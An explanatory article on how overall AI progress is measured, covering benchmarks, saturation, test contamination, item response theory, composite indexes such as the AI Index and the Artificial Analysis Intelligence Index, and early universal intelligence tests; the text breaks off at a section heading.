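# Measuring overall progress in artificial intelligence

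## Why one test cannot measure overall progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do tasks that people need intelligence to do. Its most visible products today are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can now write software, do research and operate computers. Developers, governments and buyers want to know how much AI has improved over the past year, and at which tasks.

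The change is easy to see in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Damon Binder (2026) recalls that the headline news in mid-2025 was that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. On 20 November 2026, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

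A system can lead in one field and trail in another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests. Astra led overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. A mathematician and a programmer could therefore reasonably choose different systems.

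### Inputs, capabilities and effects

Figures about AI progress measure what goes into AI, what AI can do, or how AI affects the world.

Inputs such as computing power, data and money are the easiest to count. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Ryan Othniel Kearns, 2026) plots the computation used to train language models. This computation grew tenfold every five years before 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Since then it has grown tenfold every 1.2 years, or nearly sevenfold each year. Such numbers measure effort, but a developer can use computing power badly, and a better training method can get the same result with less of it.

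Most people ultimately care about AI's effects, such as revenue, jobs, economic output and scientific results. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, while forecasters with strong track records had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, yet large effects on employment and gross domestic product had not appeared. Effects depend on prices, laws and habits as well as on the technology, and they can lag years behind it. Economic output alone would not have shown most of what happened in mathematics.

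An AI system's capability is what it can do when someone gives it a task, and the only way to find out is to test it.

### What a benchmark is

The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides benchmarks into the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, and the metric that turns answers into a score. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems from school mathematics, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the stored one.

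José Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the usual score as a weighted average:

Φ(π) = Σ p(μ) · R(π, μ)

Here π is the AI system, μ is a task in the set, R is the system's expected result on that task, and p is the task's weight. The test's designer chooses both the tasks and the weights. The results must also be on comparable scales. If one task is scored out of 1 point and another out of 10,000, the second almost entirely determines the average. The same difficulty arises when someone combines several benchmarks into one weighted score.

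The choice of tasks limits what a test score can show. In *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) distinguishes task-oriented evaluation, which checks whether a system does a given job well, from ability-oriented evaluation, which asks what the system could do or learn to do. A system can do one job very well without being able to do any other. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the result reflected the work of its engineers, who had built a great deal of chess knowledge into it, and was no evidence that the machine could do anything else.

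Current language models can do a far broader range of tasks than Deep Blue could, but the tests are still narrow, though less obviously so. The journalist Timothy B. Lee points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that benchmarks favour tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Much human work is none of these. The goal changes along the way, other people have to agree, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job went well. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

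### Floors, ceilings and saturation

A benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty, and it can distinguish only systems whose abilities fall within that range. If every task is too hard, weak and very weak systems all score near the bottom, which psychologists call a floor effect. Good and excellent systems all score near the top when every task is too easy, which is called a ceiling effect.

Lee follows one benchmark through this cycle. MMLU, published in 2020, has multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics, and blind guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score can hardly exceed 93%. The best score rose by more than 42 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but by fewer than 4 over the next two years. The gains shrank because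 the test had few questions left that the best systems could still get wrong, so anyone judging by MMLU alone would wrongly conclude that progress had nearly stopped in 2023.

This state is saturation: the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to find out how common it is. They call a benchmark saturated when its top systems are statistically alike and score near the highest level anyone has observed. If the top systems are alike at a low level, they speak of stagnation, which a new kind of model may later end. Their saturation index S compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the statistical error of that gap, SE:

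S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the best system gets 92% right and the fifth-best 90%. Akhtar and colleagues compute the error as if there were only 100 questions, the square root of the actual number, so that size alone does not make a benchmark look precise. This gives an error of about 4 points, an R of about 0.5 and an S of 0.78, which is above their threshold of 0.7 for high saturation. In their study, 29 of the 60 benchmarks exceeded that threshold.

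If the calculation used all 10,000 questions instead of the square root of that number, the error would shrink to 0.4 points and the same benchmark would count as hardly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full question counts, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but only 18% of them stayed in the same class on the five-class scale from very low to very high saturation. The ranking is therefore much more robust than the count of 29. Saturation is also not always a defect. When a benchmark properly covers a clearly defined skill, scores near the top can mean that the systems have mastered it.

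### The case of FrontierMath

FrontierMath went through the whole cycle in under two years. The research organisation Epoch AI built it with professional mathematicians because older mathematics benchmarks no longer separated the best models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. A model may reason at length and run code before submitting one answer, which earns a point only if it is correct. At launch in November 2024, Epoch AI reported that models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

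In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and estimated that AI would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. This was bolder than most of the other forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Tier 4, a set of especially hard problems that Epoch AI added in 2025, also became saturated. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the top score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also uses the word "saturated" and gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, another benchmark.

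The rise from 40% to 94% was real, though its exact size is less certain. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A model that had solved a problem with a faulty stored answer would have been marked wrong before the revision and right after it, so some of the rise may come from corrected answers. The corrections cannot explain most of it, because *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1–3 before the revision, and models solved the Tier 4 problems one after another.

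A harder test gives the best models room to improve, but it can leave most models at or near zero. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presented 68 unsolved problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must write a proof that a computer can check, within a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem. Of the first five models, four solved nothing and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Astra scored 97.6% on another mathematics benchmark in the same month, and neither score measures how good it is at mathematics. The 3% score also depends on the budget. In further attempts with more money and different set-ups, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once.

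### Leaked questions and training for the test

All this assumes that a system was not trained on the questions. But language models are trained on much of the public internet, where benchmarks are also published. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways that training exposes a model to a benchmark's content. Software that gathers training text can copy the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Developers may also fine-tune a model on exercises that resemble the benchmark, or deliberately add its questions to the training data to raise the score.

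*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes leaks, in which a test's own questions enter the training data, from optimisation for the test, in which a developer trains on look-alike examples or guesses what the grader rewards. To detect leaks, the researchers gave four publicly available models a few solved examples and one test question, and let each model keep writing after its answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, although none of this was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, together with the official solutions, and in one case repeated a typing error.

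The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong and recomputed the averages over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. Giving zero credit is harsh, since a model may well be able to solve a question it has also memorised. But the method counts only word-for-word copies, so it misses paraphrases. The corrected averages are therefore rough, but they show that the original ranking was unreliable.

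Optimisation for the test is harder to prove. The same researchers took 89 programming tasks from a known benchmark and ran two models on versions with slightly altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some altered tasks may be harder than the originals, but a programmer who understood the original task would do almost as well after a change such as a new rule about lowercase filenames.

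There is little evidence that keeping questions secret protects a benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private questions, but only four of their 60 were private. FrontierMath keeps most of its problems from the public, but OpenAI paid for its development and has access to a large part of it. Epoch AI therefore compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems that OpenAI could see in full with its results on a held-out set. On Tiers 1–3, the model scored 52% on the problems OpenAI could see and 42% on the held-out set. On Tier 4, it scored 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no sign of an unfair advantage, though a moderate one could go undetected in samples this small.

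The Erdős benchmark is attractive partly because it uses unsolved problems, whose solutions cannot leak into training data until somebody finds them. That protection weakens quickly, and by 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. If a model's training data includes any of those solutions, Epoch AI can drop the affected problems and compare all models on the rest, but each removal shortens the test.

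### From scores to abilities

According to Kearns, users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, and a mathematics benchmark matters only as evidence of that. Mathematical ability is a latent trait, which means it can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from test results. Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits through tests, has dealt with latent traits for over a century.

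Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions or with other questions of the same kind. Chance alone limits reliability. If a system can solve half of all problems of some type, its score on a random sample of 43, the size of the corrected Tier 4, will typically differ from the true 50% by about 8 points. On 295 problems, the number in Tiers 1–3, it will typically differ by about 3 points. Despite this, Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

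Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable but wrong. Similarly, ERNIE would probably repeat its perfect score on the leaked HumanEval benchmark, but that would not make the score valid. A test can also lack validity without a leak. FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so a model that finds a numerical shortcut earns the same point as one that works out the mathematics. According to 量子位, Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

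Kearns argues that many imperfect benchmarks together can give a better estimate than any one of them, because their errors average out. This works when the errors are independent. If a developer trains for all the popular benchmarks, the scores are all biased in the same direction, and averaging them does not remove the bias.

The kind of scale a number belongs to also matters. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race, where the winner may be ahead by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in what is measured. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale has a true zero. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the same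 two temperatures are about 283 and 293, a difference of less than 4%.

An ordinal scale, which only ranks systems, is enough to show that one system is better than another. Showing that AI improved faster this year than last means comparing two differences, which requires an interval scale, where equal steps represent equal gains. Calling a system "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale. A benchmark percentage is a valid count of correct answers, but as a measure of ability it can only be relied on to rank systems, because the step from 40% to 50% may not be as large as the step from 85% to 95%.

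### The item response curve

Item response theory (IRT), a family of models from psychometrics, tries to do better by giving each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty on one common scale. In a widely used version, the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the question's difficulty and a the slope, which sets how sharply the question separates test-takers near its difficulty. The result is an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

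| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success, slope 1 | Chance of success, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 0.03% |
| −2 | 12% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 4 | 98% | 99.97% |

On a logistic curve with slope 1, two units of extra ability raise the chance of success from 50% to 88%, and two more add only 10 percentage points. The floor and the ceiling are the flat ends of the curve. The curve also explains why a rise from 2% to 4% is as big an advance as one from 10% to 20%, which Todd admits to not having fully appreciated. The first rise takes 0.7 units of ability and the second takes 0.8. A rise from 10% to 12% adds the same two percentage points as the first but takes only 0.2 units.

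In practice, abilities are unknown and have to be estimated from the answers. Suppose three questions have slope 1 and difficulties −1, 0 and 2, and a test-taker gets the first two right and the third wrong. The formula gives this pattern a probability of 0.32 for an ability of 0, 0.47 for 1, 0.42 for 2 and 0.25 for 3, so the best estimate is a little above 1. If the test-taker had got all three right, the probability would keep rising as the assumed ability increased, so a perfect score sets only a lower limit on ability.

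The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no true zero and cannot support ratios. Whether its intervals mean anything outside the model is disputed. The method has spread nonetheless, and the Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

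### Factor analysis

The formula above assumes a single ability, but mathematics, programming and translation may not all depend on the same one. Factor analysis examines this question using the correlations among test scores. Suppose many students take tests in vocabulary, reading, algebra and geometry. If vocabulary scores correlate with reading scores, and algebra scores with geometry scores, but the two pairs are only weakly related, then two underlying variables, called factors, explain the pattern. If all four scores rise and fall together, one factor may be enough, and psychologists call it a general factor.

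Factor analysis is a way to find the smallest number of factors that reproduces the correlations between tests reasonably well. It gives each test a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the test depends on that factor. With a single factor, two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the actual correlation is much higher, the two tests share something that the factor leaves out.

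The analyst names each factor, for example "verbal ability", by looking at the tests with high loadings on it. The name can be wrong, because the calculation does not identify what the factor is. Kearns found one dominant factor in the benchmark results of a large collection of language models. It appeared to reflect mainly the models' size, an input their developers already knew.

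## Collections of indicators and averaged scores

The simplest way to address the narrowness of single benchmarks is to use many of them. Researchers can list the results or average them into a composite index (one number computed from several benchmarks or indicators) without a theory of what ability is.

### The EFF's catalogue of problems

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American organisation that defends civil liberties online, began to collect the best AI results in one public document. It wanted to find out how much of the talk about AI reflected real progress, and which types of AI would soon raise legal, political and safety questions.

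In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) arranged the field as a tree. Each problem, such as recognising objects in a picture, could have one or more metrics, usually with a standard set of test data. Under each metric, they listed dated scores for particular programs. The tree covered vision, games, language, speech and music, as well as safety, fairness and privacy, where some problems had no metric yet.

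Ideally, a metric would cover both what a program can learn to do and what training data it needs. Programs solved the tasks in bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles, when trained on 10,000 examples of each task, but not when trained on 1,000. A table of top scores would include only the result from 10,000 examples.

The scores came from many different programs, so the catalogue measured what the field as a whole could do, which can improve without any one machine becoming more general. Eckersley and Nasser therefore added a metric for generality, which requires a single system to solve every problem the document lists as solved, and marked it as unsolved.

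### The AI Index

EFF stopped updating the catalogue after 2017. It had also supplied data to the AI Index, then a new project at Stanford University (Stanford News, 2017). The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) now publishes the index every year.

*The 2017 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2017) separated measures of activity, such as conference attendance and venture capital, from measures of technical performance. It also introduced an experimental composite, the AI Vibrancy Index, which combined trends in universities and industry to show how lively the field was. This index can rise when enrolment and investment grow, even if AI systems perform no better.

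Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition and has nine chapters, on research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. The chapter on capabilities, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), describes fast but uneven progress up to about March 2026:

- On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, the leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year.
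- On OSWorld, which tests everyday work on a computer, accuracy rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within 6 points of human performance.
- Despite AI's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best model at reading analogue clocks was right only 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people.
- Robots succeeded at 89.4% of manipulation tasks in a simulation, but at only 12% of real household tasks.

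To show different benchmarks on one chart, the AI Index team divides the best model's score each year by the human baseline, the score that people achieved on the same test. A value of 105% means that the model scored 5% higher than the human baseline. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, the value rose from about 60% to nearly 100% in one year. Leading models of late 2025 still failed almost a quarter of the tasks, with raw scores in the same chapter of about 76% for GPT-5.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest possible value also differs between tests. If people score 90% on a test, a model can reach at most 111%. Each line follows the best model on that benchmark, so the chart, like EFF's catalogue, does not describe any single system.

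Stanford HAI's percentages for the gap between rival models need careful reading. They come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings that resemble Elo, the chess rating system. In March 2026 the best closed model had 1,503 points, and the best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, had 1,454. Stanford HAI expresses this as a lead of 3.4%, but the percentage is arbitrary because Elo ratings have no true zero. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would turn the same lead into 11%. The 49-point difference is more informative because, by the usual Elo formula, it means that voters would prefer the closed model in about 57% of comparisons.

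One of the report's warnings about benchmarks probably rests on a misreading. The chapter gives an error rate of 42% for GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, from a study that used statistics to find faulty questions. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which usually means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that are actually faulty. But several values on the chart, such as 9% and 31%, cannot be shares of 50 questions, which are always even percentages. Also, 42 out of 50 is 84%, exactly the highest precision that the chapter reports for the method. The 42 therefore seems to be a count of faulty questions among 50 suspects, which is weak evidence of the error rate in the whole benchmark.

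Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, discount the AI Index's benchmark gains because models may have memorised some of the test material. Models can often name the faulty file in a SWE-bench task from the description of the fault alone, and they do this far better for the software projects in the benchmark than for others. Margondai, Rader and colleagues still accept that models are improving, because models also passed expert level on tests with new questions and outside graders, such as the Olympiad.

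The AI Index does not combine its indicators into a total for AI as a whole. Its co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, write that the data "does not point in a single direction" and invite readers to decide for themselves. This restraint is sensible because a total would require weighting a robot's failure at housework against a model's medal in mathematics, and a care home and a university would choose very different weights.

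### One number from nine benchmarks

Many buyers still want a ranking. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, provides one with its Intelligence Index, which developers and corporate customers watch closely, according to VentureBeat. Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the score.

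| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Carry out tasks from long business projects with thousands of files | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Automate routine work across several business programs | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real software well enough for its maintainers to accept | 15% |
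| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks by typing commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Complete research tasks by typing commands | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve difficult physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions (10%) without making things up (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 questions refined from Humanity's Last Exam | 10% |

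Most of the results are percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating. To convert it, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 points out of 100 on this component and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points on the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would count twice as much. The choice of scale thus affects how much AA-Briefcase influences the index, which the table does not show.

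When version 5 launched in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50.

### What happens when the components change

The index has to change because its components saturate. A saturated benchmark adds nearly the same number of points to every leading model, so it has little effect on their order. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis removed IFBench for this reason, and in September it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To make it harder for developers to train for the test, the company also raised the weight of benchmarks with private questions or answers from 20% in June to 40% in September and 60% in October.

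By the end of October, the company had removed benchmarks that made up 54% of the weight in the June version of the index. It kept the rest only in revised forms.

A chart of the top score on the Artificial Analysis index over time would be misleading. In August, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with a score of 63. In October, the newer Opus 5.5 led with 58. The drop came with a harder set of tests, so it isn't evidence that AI got worse. For this reason, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) keeps the scores from each version separate when he shows the index beside descriptions of language models.

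New components can also change the order of models that have not changed. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the scores of 7 June, nine days before the announcement of version 4.1. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro was then ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 53.8 points to 51.5, but in the new version it was behind, by 42 to 44. Claude Opus 4.8 fell less than either, from 61.4 to 56. The June list omits the models' settings, such as how long they may reason, so different settings may explain part of the change in scores.

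The October revision had a larger effect, widening the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. 杨 (2026) points out in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that even the 12-point gap depends on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the weights. The best models that anyone could download scored 32 points, 26 behind the leader. Perhaps developers of open-weight models had trained more heavily for the public tests, which would fit the evidence of leaked questions in several such models. But the company also gave more weight to long practical tasks in the same revision, and closed models may be better at those. Because both changes came at once, the scores cannot separate the two explanations.

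Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index together with version 5 to follow capability over time on one continuous scale.

### How weights decide the ranking

Suppose that model A scores 90 on a coding test and 50 on a science test, while model B scores 70 and 68. With equal weights, A wins by 70 to 69. If coding counts for 40% and science for 60%, B wins:

A: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66

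B: 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 68 = 68.8

The order changes when the weight of the coding test falls below 47.4%, just under the 50% it has with equal weights. Both rankings are correct for their weights, and the difference between them doesn't come from measurement error. The weights can change the order only because each model is better on one of the tests. If A were better on both, it would rank first under any positive weights.

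Real models have such uneven profiles. Raschka computed category scores for Mistral Large 4, which had 26 points on version 5.0 of the index. It reached 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in general questions, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. A company that wants help with office work and a laboratory that wants help with physics would learn little from the overall score of 26. Artificial Analysis itself uses different weights in its indexes for single professions, based on how often people need each ability in that field. Its index for finance and accounting gives 30% to AA-Briefcase.

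Equal weights are not neutral, because the weight of each area then depends on how many benchmarks cover it. Splitting coding into two benchmarks, for example, doubles its weight. One alternative is to infer the weights from the data, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. In a plain average, a very high score in one area can also make up for a very low score in another, so some scorecards of human abilities use averages that penalise weak areas.

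### The trade-off between diversity and stability

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt compare a collection of tests to an election in which the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. Some collections average the scores, as the Intelligence Index does. Others rank the models on each test and combine only the rankings.

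The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings into one can meet three modest conditions at once. If every voter prefers A to B, the combined ranking must place A above B. No single voter may dictate the result. The order of A and B must depend only on how voters rank those two, not on where they rank C.

Average rank is a common method, but adding a model to the comparison can change the order of the models already in it. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks and B beats A on two. A has an average rank of 1.4 and B has 1.6, so A leads. A weaker model, C, then joins the comparison. It comes last on the three tasks that A wins and between B and A on the other two, for an average rank of 2.6. A's average rank rises to 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

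Averaging the scores avoids this problem but is sensitive to the spread of scores on each test. In the earlier example, suppose errors in the coding test's answer key reduce A's score from 90 to 85 and leave B's at 70. A still ranks first on that test, but B now has the higher equal-weight average, 69 to 67.5.

Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of existing collections. Diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models, and sensitivity is how much the overall ranking moves after changes that should not matter. Across seven collections that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse collections tended to be more sensitive. If all tasks rank the models identically, reweighting them cannot change the overall ranking, but one task would have been enough. Tasks that disagree provide more information, but they also make the overall ranking depend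 on how their results are combined.

The choice of weights is a problem for any index of general capability, because such an index needs to cover diverse tasks. It affects small differences between models much more than large ones. A one-point lead of Claude Opus 5.5 over GPT-6 Astra could easily disappear under other reasonable weights, but a new model that beats its predecessor on every component will have a higher average under all of them.

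### Costs that scores leave out

A leaderboard can also miss progress because it records only results. Fernando Martínez-Plumed, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (2018) that every result requires resources, including data, expert knowledge, human supervision, software, computing power and development time. If a new system matches the old record with a tenth of the training data, the field has advanced, yet the top score stays the same. Conversely, the top score sometimes rises mainly because of a larger budget. Developers also spend resources on training only once, while users spend them on every task and often have to check the work.

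One proposal is to treat performance and each cost as a separate dimension. A system is on the Pareto frontier if no other system is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Progress means expanding this frontier by achieving a combination of performance and cost that was previously out of reach. This method doesn't require weighting the dimensions. A user who knows how much each cost matters can still combine them all into one number, but that number reflects that user's priorities.

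One case study is DeepMind's series of programs for the board game Go. The original AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them, but a score for playing strength alone would not show this reduced need for human data.

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis began to report some of these costs by publishing the average price of completing one task from its index.

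| Model, June 2026 | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 |

All four are on the frontier relative to one another, because each higher score costs more. GPT-5.5 scored one point below Opus 4.8 at little more than half the price, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did a task for about a twenty-fifth of the price of GPT-5.5. The company also publishes the time per task, which ranged from 1.5 to 13.5 minutes. These figures cover the cost of running a model, but not the data and labour used to build it or the hours people spend checking its output.

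### An audit of the public record

Finding out whether AI is advancing because of more computing power or better methods requires data on both costs and capabilities for the same systems. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how often the public record contains both. The audit covers 62 selected systems up to 12 August 2026, 27 closed and 35 open-weight. It measures capability by the time horizon from the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

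Of the 62 systems, 43 have estimates of training computation and 26 have time horizons, but only seven have both. All the open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 lack a compute estimate, including every one from 2026. A line fitted to the seven systems with both measures therefore describes only older closed models, and it can't show whether the same relation holds for the newest ones.

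Of the 71 substantive quantitative events that Costa counted, mostly benchmark results, 52 (73%) came from METR's programme. METR's measurements all share tasks and methods, so an error in these could affect most of the record. The percentage describes Costa's selection, not AI evaluation in general. METR also publishes two time horizons per system, one for 50% success and one for 80%, so the 52 results seem to cover only 26 systems. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%.

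The audit then considers whether scores from an old and a new version fit on one scale, a problem that arises with every revision of the Intelligence Index. The usual method is to take systems scored on both versions and calculate how much the new score changes for each one-point change in the old score. If this conversion rate is 1, the versions differ only by a constant and show the same pace of progress.

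Costa compared seven systems with results on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), or an increase of about 2.3 times. Switching versions partway through a chart could therefore produce part of an apparent acceleration.

Costa compared MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, on six systems, and the result depended on the scale. After converting the percentages to the ability units of the logistic curve, Costa found a rate of 0.98, practically no change of pace. The rate was 1.31 with raw percentages and 1.98 with their logarithms. MMLU-Pro has different questions and more answer options, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability.

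Both samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a real difference, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. Costa's samples reach that level only if the conversion rate is off by about 25%. Detecting a 10% error would require about 31 systems in common for METR's versions and 23 for the MMLU pair, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Costa therefore recommends that benchmark makers plan for the change and run both the old and new versions on a panel of systems chosen from across the range of earlier scores.

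## Universal tests of intelligence that do not start from humans

People chose the tasks in all these collections, and the scores are meaningful only in comparison with those of people or other systems. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, has worked since the late 1990s on tests whose difficulty would be derived from mathematics. An examiner could give them to a person, an ape or a machine of unknown design.

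### What an IQ score means for a machine

In February 2011, soon after IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to have their machines take human IQ tests, though he doubted that anyone would accept in the near future. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a program written in 2003 had already taken such tests. An undergraduate wrote it with a quarter of a semester's work. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and it could continue series such as 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 and complete words with missing parts. It guessed the answers to every other kind of question, but scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests.

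Nobody thought the program was as intelligent as an average person. People who are good at continuing number series tend to be good at many other things, so a short test of that skill also indicates their other abilities. The program could continue number series but lacked those other abilities, so the test did not have the construct validity for the program that it had for humans.

Psychologists could look for questions that people can answer and programs can't. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Programmers learn to beat each version, the designers make the next one harder, and eventually some people fail it too. Such a test separates humans from current machines, but it doesn't measure the intelligence of either.

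A deeper problem is that an IQ score is a position within a population. A score of 100 is the average for people, but machines have no natural population to average over. Psychologists also estimate a question's difficulty from the share of people who answer it correctly. With machines, that share depends on which programs someone happened to include. A thousand copies of the 2003 program would make number series look like the easiest questions in the test. A programmer could also write a program that fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones. IQ is therefore a population-based measure, one whose scale depends on which test-takers and tests are in the data. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo want to work out a task's difficulty from the task itself, before anyone has attempted it.

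### Difficulty from the length of a program

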